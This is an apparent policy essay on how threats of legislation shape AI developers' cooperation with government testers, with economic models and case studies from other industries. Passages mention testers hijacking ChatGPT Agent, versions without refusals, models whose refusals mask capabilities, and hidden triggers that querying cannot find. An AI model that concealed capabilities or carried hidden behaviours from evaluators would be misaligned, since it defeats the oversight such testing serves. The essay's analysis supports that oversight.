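In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter negotiating over how far to cut pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a binding standard, and both sides know how likely that is. In their model, the polluter accepts any agreement that costs it less than the expected cost of the law, which is the cost of complying multiplied by the probability that the law passes. The regulator may accept a smaller cut than the law would achieve, because the law is uncertain and more expensive to run.

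Both sides can therefore gain from an agreement, but pollution may end up higher or lower than it would have been under the law. The result depends largely on how strong the threat is and who has the bargaining power. If the polluter can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will offer just enough for the regulator to accept. Likewise, the fact that everyone signed an AI testing agreement does not show that it achieves as much as legislation would have.

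In John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the prospect of a law depends on whether the citizens who want it organise. They have to pay to organise before they can influence policy, and firms can clean up just enough to make organising not worth the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign costs its supporters 10 and the law would be worth 14 to them. If the firms voluntarily provide 5 of that 14, the law would add only 9, so the supporters don't campaign and the firms avoid the law.

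In this model the public can still gain, since it gets some improvement and saves the cost of a campaign. But firms do less when their opponents find it harder to organise, and if the campaign cost 14 or more, the firms would not have to do anything. People worried about AI are many and scattered, which usually makes organising expensive. A developer that can point to existing government tests gives them another reason to spend their effort elsewhere.

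Matthieu Glachant's *Non-binding voluntary agreements* (2007) considers polluters' promises that no court will enforce, made under the threat that a legislature open to lobbying will limit pollution by law. A polluter keeps such a promise only if breaking it would revive the threat. Government testing agreements without penalties depend on the same condition, as did the plastics scheme after the Commission stopped watching it closely.

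*Legislative Threats* (2008), by the legal scholar Guy Halfteck, argues that legislators often get the conduct they want by threatening a law rather than passing one. On this view, the number of statutes a legislature passes is a poor measure of its influence, because a bill that never leaves committee may still have changed how people behave. Some of these bills may also have had no effect, and a list of failed bills doesn't show which ones did.

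### A simple calculation

This illustration combines parts of these models and applies them to testers' access. Let *p* be the chance of legislation if a firm refuses to give testers access and *q* the chance if it cooperates. Let *L* be the law's cost to the firm, *K* the cost of giving access, and *d* a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces *L* because the firm would bear that cost later.

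A firm that refuses expects to lose *p* × *d* × *L*. A firm that cooperates pays *K* now and still expects to lose *q* × *d* × *L*, because the law may come anyway. It does better to cooperate if

*K* < (*p* − *q*) × *d* × *L*.

Suppose the chance of a law is 30 per cent if the firm refuses and 20 per cent if it cooperates, the law would cost the firm $2 billion, and the discount factor is 0.8. The threat then makes it worthwhile for the firm to spend up to $160 million (0.1 × 0.8 × $2 billion) on cooperation. *K* has to include all the firm's costs of giving access, such as engineers' time, the risk that secrets leak, and sales lost if testing delays a launch.

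At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a factor of 0.8 means the law is a little over two years away. If it were five years away, the factor would fall to about 0.62 and the threat would justify only $124 million. That amount would be much lower still if managers' bonuses depended only on the coming year's results.

The table keeps the law's cost at $2 billion and the discount factor at 0.8, and changes only the two probabilities.

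| Situation | *p* | *q* | Cooperation the threat justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.30 | 0.20 | $160 million |
| Legislation is certain either way | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| The legislature is nearly deadlocked | 0.02 | 0.01 | $16 million |
| Legislation is more likely whatever the firm does | 0.60 | 0.50 | $160 million |
| The firm believes that cooperation will prevent the law | 0.30 | 0 | $480 million |
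| Test results would help to pass the law | 0.30 | 0.35 | Less than nothing: access adds $80 million to the expected cost of the law |

A firm has almost the same incentive whether the legislature is certain to pass the law or unable to pass anything. This is a numerical version of Börzel and Risse's paradox. The gap between *p* and *q* can be wide only when legislators can act and the firm's conduct might change their minds.

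The probability *q* also depends on what legislators can see. They can easily find out whether a developer has signed an agreement with CAISI, but not whether its engineers answered the testers' questions. If signing costs $20 million and full access costs $150 million, and both lower the chance of a law by ten percentage points, the firm will sign but not give full access. In the base example, full access would be worth the money if legislators could distinguish it from signing alone. The threat of legislation can therefore lead a firm to admit testers without giving them meaningful access. It can encourage further changes, such as repairing a safeguard, only if legislators can see them.

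The calculation assumes that the firm weighs its expected costs carefully, but nobody knows *p* or *q* to within ten percentage points. It also assumes that the law would hurt the firm. A large developer may expect a testing law to hurt smaller rivals more, in which case its true *L* is smaller than its compliance costs, and the law might even benefit it. The threat would then work on the firms least able to afford cooperation.

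### Free riding

A firm saves the full $160 million only if its decision alone lowers the chance of legislation by ten percentage points. If five developers contribute equally to that reduction, each lowers the chance by two points and saves itself 0.02 × 0.8 × $2 billion, or $32 million. Its cooperation also saves each of the other four $32 million, but they do not pay for it.

If access costs each developer $100 million and all five cooperate, each saves $160 million, for a net gain of $60 million. But a developer that refuses while the other four cooperate saves $128 million and pays nothing. Every developer therefore has an incentive to refuse, so none cooperates and the chance of a law stays at 30 per cent.

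Scholz's polluter faced a similar temptation, but if it cheated, the regulator could respond by enforcing the rules strictly against that polluter alone. If a legislature responds to one developer's refusal by passing a law, it punishes the other four as well. Developers could discipline one another through a trade association or public criticism, but a company racing the other four to market may not care much about their opinion.

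The shares need not be equal. Legislators probably pay most attention to the best-known developer, and if that company accounted for half the reduction, its share would justify $80 million. Free riding is therefore likely to be worst among smaller developers, newcomers and publishers of open weights, whose conduct few legislators follow.

Legislators could also make each developer's choice decisive by announcing that they will pass the law unless all five cooperate. One refusal would then raise the chance of the law passing from 20 to 30 per cent, so each developer would again have a reason to spend up to $160 million. This works only if each developer expects the rest to cooperate, because it gains nothing from cooperating if another refuses. A sixth developer that nobody had counted could also undermine the arrangement by refusing.

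Another remedy is to write the law so that it treats cooperative firms better. Suppose a developer with a good record would bear only half the cost, $1 billion. If the other four developers cooperate, one that refuses faces a 22 per cent chance of the full law, an expected cost of $352 million after discounting. One that cooperates faces a 20 per cent chance of the lighter version, an expected cost of $160 million. The difference is $192 million, six times the $32 million when the law treats all firms alike. This brings a threat against an industry closer to an enforcement pyramid, but someone has to judge which firms cooperated, and the obvious candidate would be the testing body.

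### The promise not to legislate

Talking up the threat of legislation does not increase cooperation if it raises the chance of a law by the same amount whether or not companies cooperate. In the table, raising that chance from 30 to 60 per cent has no effect if the chance after cooperating also rises, from 20 to 50 per cent. A believable promise not to legislate if companies cooperate triples the spending on cooperation that the threat justifies, from $160 million to $480 million, without increasing the threat.

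Promises not to legislate are hard to make. A committee chair in Congress can shelve a bill, but can't stop another committee, the other chamber or a state legislature from taking up the idea, and no Congress can bind the next one. A British government with a Commons majority controls most of what Parliament passes, so its promise is more credible until the next election. In either country, the testers can't make promises on the legislature's behalf.

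Successful testing may also weaken the government's reason for holding off on legislation. Each frank answer from a developer makes the government less dependent on voluntary cooperation, and after a few years it may know enough to write the law it had put off. This gives developers another reason to withhold some information from the testers. The government could remedy this by promising that the law will depend on how developers respond to findings, so that promptly fixing a problem found in testing counts in their favour.

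Legislators can make restraint more believable by publishing the conditions under which they would drop the bill, because a published promise is harder to break than a private one. They will also have to deal with the industry again, which gives them a reason to keep their word. The Commission was reluctant to override employers and unions because it wanted to protect later talks, and the same motive gives a company reason to believe an official's promises but also to doubt the official's threats.

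The threat of legislation also weakens if the legislature holds back for too long. Suppose a developer agrees to give access, and the legislature shelves the bill and moves on. If the developer then withdraws, the chance of a law may rise only from 20 to 22 per cent. That would justify spending only $32 million on continued cooperation, compared with $160 million under the original threat. Kazama warns that governments tend to stop following what companies do once self-regulation is in place, and lose the knowledge they would need to step in.

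An expiry date can keep legislators' attention on a testing arrangement. When the EU adopted a faster way of making rules for securities markets, the European Parliament insisted on a sunset clause, which limited how long the Commission's powers would last and required a review before they could be renewed. A testing arrangement could also expire on a set date and be replaced by a binding rule unless the legislature renewed it. Developers would then know when their record would be reviewed, although they might cooperate more in the months before the review than at other times.

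### Lobbying as the alternative to cooperation

A firm that wants to avoid a law can also lobby against it. In the example, each percentage point off the chance of legislation is worth $16 million to a developer. If giving the government access to its model costs $100 million and lowers the chance by ten points, the developer pays $10 million a point. If lobbyists can lower the chance for $5 million a point, the developer will hire them first. Lobbying also doesn't require the developer to show the government its model.

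Lobbying also makes cooperation less valuable. Suppose it halves both probabilities, to 15 and 10 per cent. The gap shrinks to five points, so the threat of legislation justifies spending only $80 million on cooperation, and a developer that would have spent $100 million on access no longer does. The firms most able to influence legislators will therefore tend to have the weakest reason to satisfy the testers. Free riding affects lobbying too, since every firm benefits when a bill fails, but companies have long shared the cost of lobbying through trade associations.

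Dirk Lehmkuhl's study of European competition policy, summarised by Héritier and Lehmkuhl, shows how a threatened party can respond by strengthening its own position. Member states wanted to curb the European Commission's independence. The Commission issued non-binding guidelines to bypass them, won support from the European courts, and enlisted national authorities and private parties in enforcement. Lehmkuhl credits these moves, not the shadow of hierarchy, with making the policy more effective. A developer with enough allies in government could likewise make itself hard to regulate.

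Even developers that intend to fight every bill have a reason to let government testers in, because cooperation can help their lobbying. A lobbyist who argues that a law is unnecessary needs an example of the voluntary system working, and a signed testing agreement is a good one. But an agreement is most useful for this if the tests are easy to describe at a hearing and unlikely to find anything that would justify a law.

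## Why developers show government testers more or less

A lobbyist can cite a signed testing agreement whether the testers had a month with the model's inner workings or two days with the public version. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how deeply testers can examine a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The table draws mostly on that paper.

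| What the developer provides | What testers can conclude |
|---|---|
| The public version, after release or a few days before | How the product treats ordinary users and whether it has obvious weaknesses; refusals may hide what the model can do |
| Early versions from partway through training | How fast a dangerous skill is developing, although the final model may differ |
| A version trained without refusals, with the filters off | Roughly how much the model would help someone who got past its safeguards |
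| The model's written reasoning | Whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it declined |
| Permission to retrain the model on the testers' own data | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities, which matters most if the developer will publish the weights |
| Full access to its internal calculations | Whether it has hidden behaviours that its answers don't reveal |
| Details of the training data and safeguards, and the developer's own test results | Where to look for problems, and whether the developer's claims hold up |
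| Engineers' time | Whether an odd result comes from the model or from a mistake in the test |

Testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, because they have no time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More of one kind of access often can't make up for a lack of another. Testers with four days can't make much use of a long document on the training data. Even with months to read it, they would struggle to find a hidden trigger in a model if they could only send the model questions.

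### What a developer gains and risks

Outside testers can find weaknesses that the developer missed, and their involvement gives customers and governments more reason to trust the developer's claims. But deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues mention that some technical outputs let a tester work out a model's size and design, and that a leaked list of ways around the safeguards would help attackers. They think controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar precautions can probably manage these risks.

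Those precautions don't protect a developer from a government that acts on what it learns, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted exports of two Anthropic models after a finding about their safeguards. In an invented example, fixing a serious weakness before release saves a developer $50 million, and a sanction costs it $200 million. If one finding in ten leads to the sanction, a finding is worth $30 million to the developer on average. If one in four does, the average gain is zero, and at any higher rate the developer would rather nobody found the weakness.

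A harsher sanction for bad results can therefore leave the testers knowing less. Cooperation can make a law more likely in the same way (the case in which *q* is larger than *p*). A sanction for hiding information leaves the testers knowing more, but only if somebody notices that the developer hid it.

### When silence counts as bad news

In some markets, when a firm withholds information about its product, buyers can infer that the information is unfavorable. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed this separately in 1981. They considered sellers who can prove their product's quality and can't lie about it, but can stay silent.

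If models' safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knew its score and could prove it at no cost, every developer scoring above 0 would publish, even without a law requiring it. If nobody published, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the silent ones average 25, and those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until customers assumed that any silent developer had scored 0.

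The argument fails if customers can't be sure that the developer has a score to publish. Ronald Dye worked out this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If half of all developers never run the test and customers can't tell which ones, every tested developer that scores below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result. The need to protect secrets can also keep developers silent. If everyone knows the developer has a score, but publishing it gives away secrets worth 10 points, developers that score below 20 stay silent.

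Outsiders can't tell which tests a developer ran, which version it gave the government or what the testers asked for and didn't get. The testers know when a developer has refused them a version without safeguards, but they can't penalise the developer, and legislators rarely hear about the refusal.

A standard public form might help. If every developer had to state for each release whether it had provided each item in the table, a blank would look suspicious. The form would be less useful against a developer that gave the testers everything they asked for but didn't mention a weakness only its own engineers knew about.

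### Leniency for firms that report themselves

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) explains how a government can get firms to admit violations. Suppose a violation carries a fine of $10 million and the regulator catches one violator in ten. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay $1 million, so it will report itself if the fine for doing so is $950,000. This barely weakens deterrence, because breaking the rule still costs about $1 million on average, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating firms that confess. Firms would have no reason to confess if they still had to pay the full $10 million, but if confessing reduced the fine to zero, they could break the rule and then report themselves to avoid paying.

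Officials who can test models but can't penalize developers have no penalty to reduce in return for disclosure. Leniency becomes useful once another part of government can punish a developer, for example by restricting its exports. Officials could then promise to treat a weakness more mildly if the developer reported it than if they discovered it themselves. The promise would also have to cover weaknesses found by government testers whom the developer had let in, since a developer can't report a problem it doesn't know about.

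The best-known working example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake a few weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

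NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still investigate and record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover violations that involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

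NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its staff use the reports to alert the FAA and airlines to hazards such as confusing charts. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often something goes wrong, because people choose whether to report. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have also improved, and nobody can say how much of the increase in safety is due to the reports.

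The system gets information partly because the FAA can suspend a licence. Without that threat, pilots would have much less use for a waiver. The separation between NASA and the FAA also helps, whereas CAISI belongs to the same department as the officials who control exports. Airlines gain from hearing about one another's near misses, but an AI developer may worry that a rival will exploit its admission.

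### Britain's record of access

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised, before the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, to give UK AISI their latest models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had done so. The AI Safety Newsletter, summarising Politico's report, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the companies that had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without letting UK AISI test it first, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

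Politico relied partly on anonymous sources, and it may have missed some tests because companies and governments usually keep work on unreleased models secret. The AI Security Institute itself had announced in February 2024 that testing of unreleased models had begun. By the end of the year, it and its American counterpart had published results from joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

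Britain passed no AI law in the meantime, so legal compulsion can't explain the improvement. The institute may have become better at testing. The threat of legislation may also have helped. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, had said during the election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests.

In February 2025 the press reported that the British government had delayed its plans to regulate AI. On 25 March Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and soon offered it to all its free users. A Google product head explained that the release was "experimental". Google published a short report after 22 days and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 international AI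 summit in Seoul. Google then told TIME that UK AISI had tested the model but received it only after the release.

Google said it was keeping its Seoul commitments, which required it to report on its models' risks and explain any part governments played in testing. Late testing therefore didn't in itself break those commitments, but it did fall short of the promise made before Bletchley, as the Ada Lovelace Institute describes it. Google may have become less careful because the threat of a law was fading or because of competition, and one release isn't enough to tell which. The company did answer after publicity, but five months late. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, expects this kind of pressure to work only while governments and the public are paying attention.

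Some developers have given testers much more access. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave it versions that did not refuse requests and let it see the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and its work led OpenAI to make fixes. CAISI found a way to take control of ChatGPT Agent under certain conditions, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. Developers can therefore give meaningful access and act on findings without the threat of a penalty. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to make these repairs, and neither account mentions a delayed launch.

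Testers' expertise also seems to affect how much developers show them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with several discoveries and CAISI with none in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. In April 2026 it was also the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

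On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first such omission for an Anthropic model, which seems to conflict with Politico's account of Claude 3. Anthropic had given no public reason, although an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* said no organisation outside the United States had the model. By contrast, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

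Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official defending this as existing policy because "they're American companies". On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British threat against the developers would have been of limited use in September, because the obstacle was at least partly a request from their own government.

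### Promises to the White House

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. The commitments included outside testing, information sharing and better protection of model weights. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text didn't explain how test results would affect a release, or whether outsiders would test the final version of a model.

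*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the companies kept these promises. The team turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies from what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

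The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined a year after the first group, scored 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because of their agreements with the American testing body. A company earns that point for signing an agreement that allows access, regardless of how much access the testers actually received.

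Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two figures for the average, 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower one fits its other results, since eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67 per cent. Every company publicly reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but even OpenAI did not earn the point for reporting limitations.

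A company that scored zero may have done nothing, or it may have acted without publishing anything, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. Companies may also have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The study also doesn't compare the companies' conduct before and after they signed, so some may have scored well for things they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet it and making clear what they changed.

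## What happened in other industries when regulation was threatened

Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the promises AI companies made to the White House had changed what the companies did. Economists have had better data on older industries. They could track drug prices, credit card rates and factory emissions for years, and in some cases compare firms that had a lot to fear from regulation with firms that had little.

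### Prices under political threat

In early 1993 President Clinton set up a task force on health care under Hillary Clinton. That spring, leaks suggested that it would propose price controls on drugs. Over the year in which the plan took shape, drug company shares lost more than 40 per cent of their value relative to the market, by one measure. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) examined whether the companies held prices down to head off regulation, mainly using the list prices of 106 best-selling drugs between 1989 and 1996.

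In 1990 Merck promised to raise its prices no faster than inflation, but at first no other major drug company joined it. By March 1993 nine companies had made the promise, and about a dozen more followed that year. Their trade association asked the Justice Department for an exemption from antitrust law so that it could enforce the promise with independent audits and measures against companies that broke it. The department refused on 1 October. AI developers that agreed among themselves to delay risky releases might meet the same antitrust objection.

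The companies seem to have coordinated anyway. In the six months to October 1993 they changed 162 of the list prices in the data, and 82 of those changes were increases of almost exactly 4.2 per cent. In earlier periods no more than one or two increases were that size. The figure was odd because general inflation had been below 4 per cent since the middle of 1991. The only match that Ellison and Wolfram could find was the rise in drug makers' own prices during 1992. If that was the source, the companies had based their promised limit on their own earlier price increases.

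Companies that sold more to the elderly had more to fear, since Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, gave the government a ready way to control their prices. These companies were more likely to choose a price increase of 4.2 per cent, but the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The time left on a company's patents, another measure of vulnerability, made no difference. An earlier version of the study, Ellison and Wolfram's *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, had found that companies with longer patents slowed their price increases more than competitors in 1992 and 1994, with no clear difference in 1993. The evidence that companies coordinated is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the most threatened companies led the effort.

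List prices are public, but large buyers negotiate discounts in private. Ellison and Wolfram also had data on the prices buyers actually paid for antibiotics. Increases in these prices varied less than a year earlier but did not cluster sharply at 4.2 per cent. The companies may have tried to hold down real prices and failed, or they may have cared mainly about the prices politicians could look up. The second possibility resembles a developer signing a testing agreement and then giving the testers very little.

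On 11 November 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he would like to see lower credit card interest rates. One business day later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14 per cent, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8 per cent. Within about a week, bank lobbying and a White House retraction had made the cap unlikely to pass the House, according to *Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002). By the end of April 1992, newspapers were treating the threat as nearly over.

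Average card rates fell by more than half a percentage point within a year and by more than two points within three years. Stango compared nearly 200 issuers and found that the 20 largest, which Congress was watching, may have cut their rates by a point more than the rest. But AT&T and other companies from outside banking had recently entered the market and competed mainly with the large issuers. Better credit scoring also let issuers charge different customers different rates. Stango accepts that these changes could explain a good part of the fall.

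The published article, Stango (2003), relies on share prices, which gave a cleaner test. In the ten days after the threat of regulation, the shares of large credit card issuers lost more than 10 per cent, while the market lost nearly 4 per cent. When an issuer announced a rate cut while the threat lasted, its shares gained more than 10 per cent on average, after allowing for movements in the market, and its rivals' shares gained 4 to 6 per cent. Cuts announced at other times had no reliable effect on the issuer's shares or its rivals'.

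Investors normally have little reason to welcome a competitor's price cut. The most likely explanation is that each cut reduced the chance of the cap, which helped issuers that had done nothing. If so, the market data show the free riding that the economic models predict. However, the result rests on only three announcements made under the threat, compared with 13 made at other times. Reclassifying one cut, announced a day after the threat had supposedly ended, makes the effect smaller and less certain.

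Neither industry quickly raised prices to recover lost income after the threat of regulation receded. The Clinton plan failed in September 1994, and Ellison and Wolfram saw little sign by 1996 that the most affected companies were raising prices faster to catch up. Card rates also stayed low, and Stango suspects that the threat never entirely went away. When a rumour later spread that President Clinton was reconsidering a cap, shares in three specialist card companies fell by an average of 11 per cent in a day, then recovered when the White House denied it. Competition may also have kept card rates down.

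Testing access would probably be less durable than a price cut. A company can't reverse a price cut without its customers noticing. But a developer has to grant access again for every model, and it can give testers less time with the next one without announcing it, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Voluntary schemes with weak sanctions

During the 1980s Americans came to distrust the chemical industry as a whole, partly because of the deadly accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal. The share who viewed it favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's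 board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government each year to track 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the program at any time, and because these firms were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

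Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse, but they found no sign that it helped.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same years, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. The faster improvement came from firms outside Responsible Care, while members improved at about their previous pace. The totals hide this difference and could have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the firms that had stayed out. They also think membership can work as a "smoke screen", because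 outsiders find it harder to tell a careful firm from a careless one when both have signed the same code.

Their study relies on emissions that plants report themselves, and members may have reported more fully than others, which would make them look dirtier. Its models explain little of the difference in improvement between firms. Responsible Care may also have improved things that the emissions data don't cover, such as worker safety. Still, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found that the programme suffered from collective action problems, in which each firm leaves the effort to others.

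The industry responded that Responsible Care had changed. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association had by then replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders would verify. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance. He says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care improve.

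In 2011 the government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England, under which hundreds of companies and other organisations made voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Ministers said they might regulate if the voluntary approach failed, but the threat was vague. Cécile Knai and colleagues evaluated the food pledges in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?* (2015). They read the companies' published plans and progress reports and judged whether the Deal had brought about each action.

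Knai and colleagues concluded that most of the companies' actions under the Public Health Responsibility Deal were probably already under way or would have happened anyway. The pledges also favoured giving people information over measures with better evidence behind them, such as higher prices or limits on marketing, which were left out. The researchers had to rely on what companies chose to report, much of it vague, and their judgements about motive could be wrong in either direction. But they did consider what the companies would have done without the Deal, which cannot be determined by counting signatures.

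Drinks companies changed their behaviour once they knew what a law would cost them. In March 2016 the British government announced a tax on sugary drinks that would start two years later and exempt drinks below a set sugar level. Scarborough and colleagues (2020) found that the share of drinks above that level fell from about half to 15 per cent by early 2019, and much of the change came before the tax began. Each company could avoid the tax by changing its own recipes, whatever its competitors did. A law that exempts firms that behave well therefore avoids much of the free-rider problem. However, this tax had already been announced, so it was more than a threat.

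### Self-regulation with a regulator behind it

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied industrial sites covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They asked which of the sites that committed to this self-policing then complied better with the law.

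Sites were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat. Sites with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

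The finding about explicit threats weakens the case for frightening AI developers into cooperating. A company that signs up because an official has just threatened it may do only the minimum needed to satisfy that official. Another possible explanation is that regulators threatened the worst companies. In Short and Toffel's results, steady inspection seems to have done more than explicit threats. Inspection requires a body with both the right to look and the power to act on what it finds.

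The European Commission did little such checking of the paper and plastics schemes that Héritier and Eckert studied. They looked closely at two industries, so their evidence cannot separate the effect of the threat from other differences between them. The PVC makers, whose scheme the study found ineffective, later reported recycling more than the 200,000 tonnes a year they had promised to reach by 2010. Héritier and Eckert may have judged the scheme too early, or the industry may have set itself an easy target.

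Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes INPO's work and takes its title from the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO sends teams of experts, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to spend days inside each plant. It keeps the plants' grades from the public but reveals them at a closed meeting of the companies' chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members.

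INPO cannot close a reactor, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO's relationship with the NRC is the closest precedent for a testing body that has expertise and access but relies on another body to impose sanctions.

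The best-known failure of INPO's private pressure was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. With the plant closed, INPO's criticism became hard to ignore. INPO wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

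Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in safety, but his book covers only one industry and has no comparison group. Two other factors may also have helped: the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, and plants earn more when they run without interruption. Inspectors with access to a plant could still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the NRC had failed to notice during years of inspections.

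### Five conditions and frontier AI

The cases differ in how many firms had to cooperate, whether outsiders could see what those firms did, how strong the threat was, how long it lasted, and whether a regulator already had the power to act.

| Case | Firms | Visible conduct | Strength of threat | Persistence | Regulator able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug prices | More than 20 large companies | List prices, but not discounts | Strong in 1993 | Faded during 1994 | None over prices |
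| US credit card rates | About 20 that politicians watched, among hundreds | Advertised rates | Strong for a week, then weaker | About six months, with a later scare | None over a national cap |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 | Emissions, but few management practices | Vague | Continuous | Yes for pollution laws, but not for the codes |
| Public Health Responsibility Deal | Hundreds | Labels and recipes, but not motives | Weak | Weak throughout | None over the pledges |
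| Sites under the Clean Air Act | Many | Much of it, to inspectors | Varied with inspections | Continuous | Yes |
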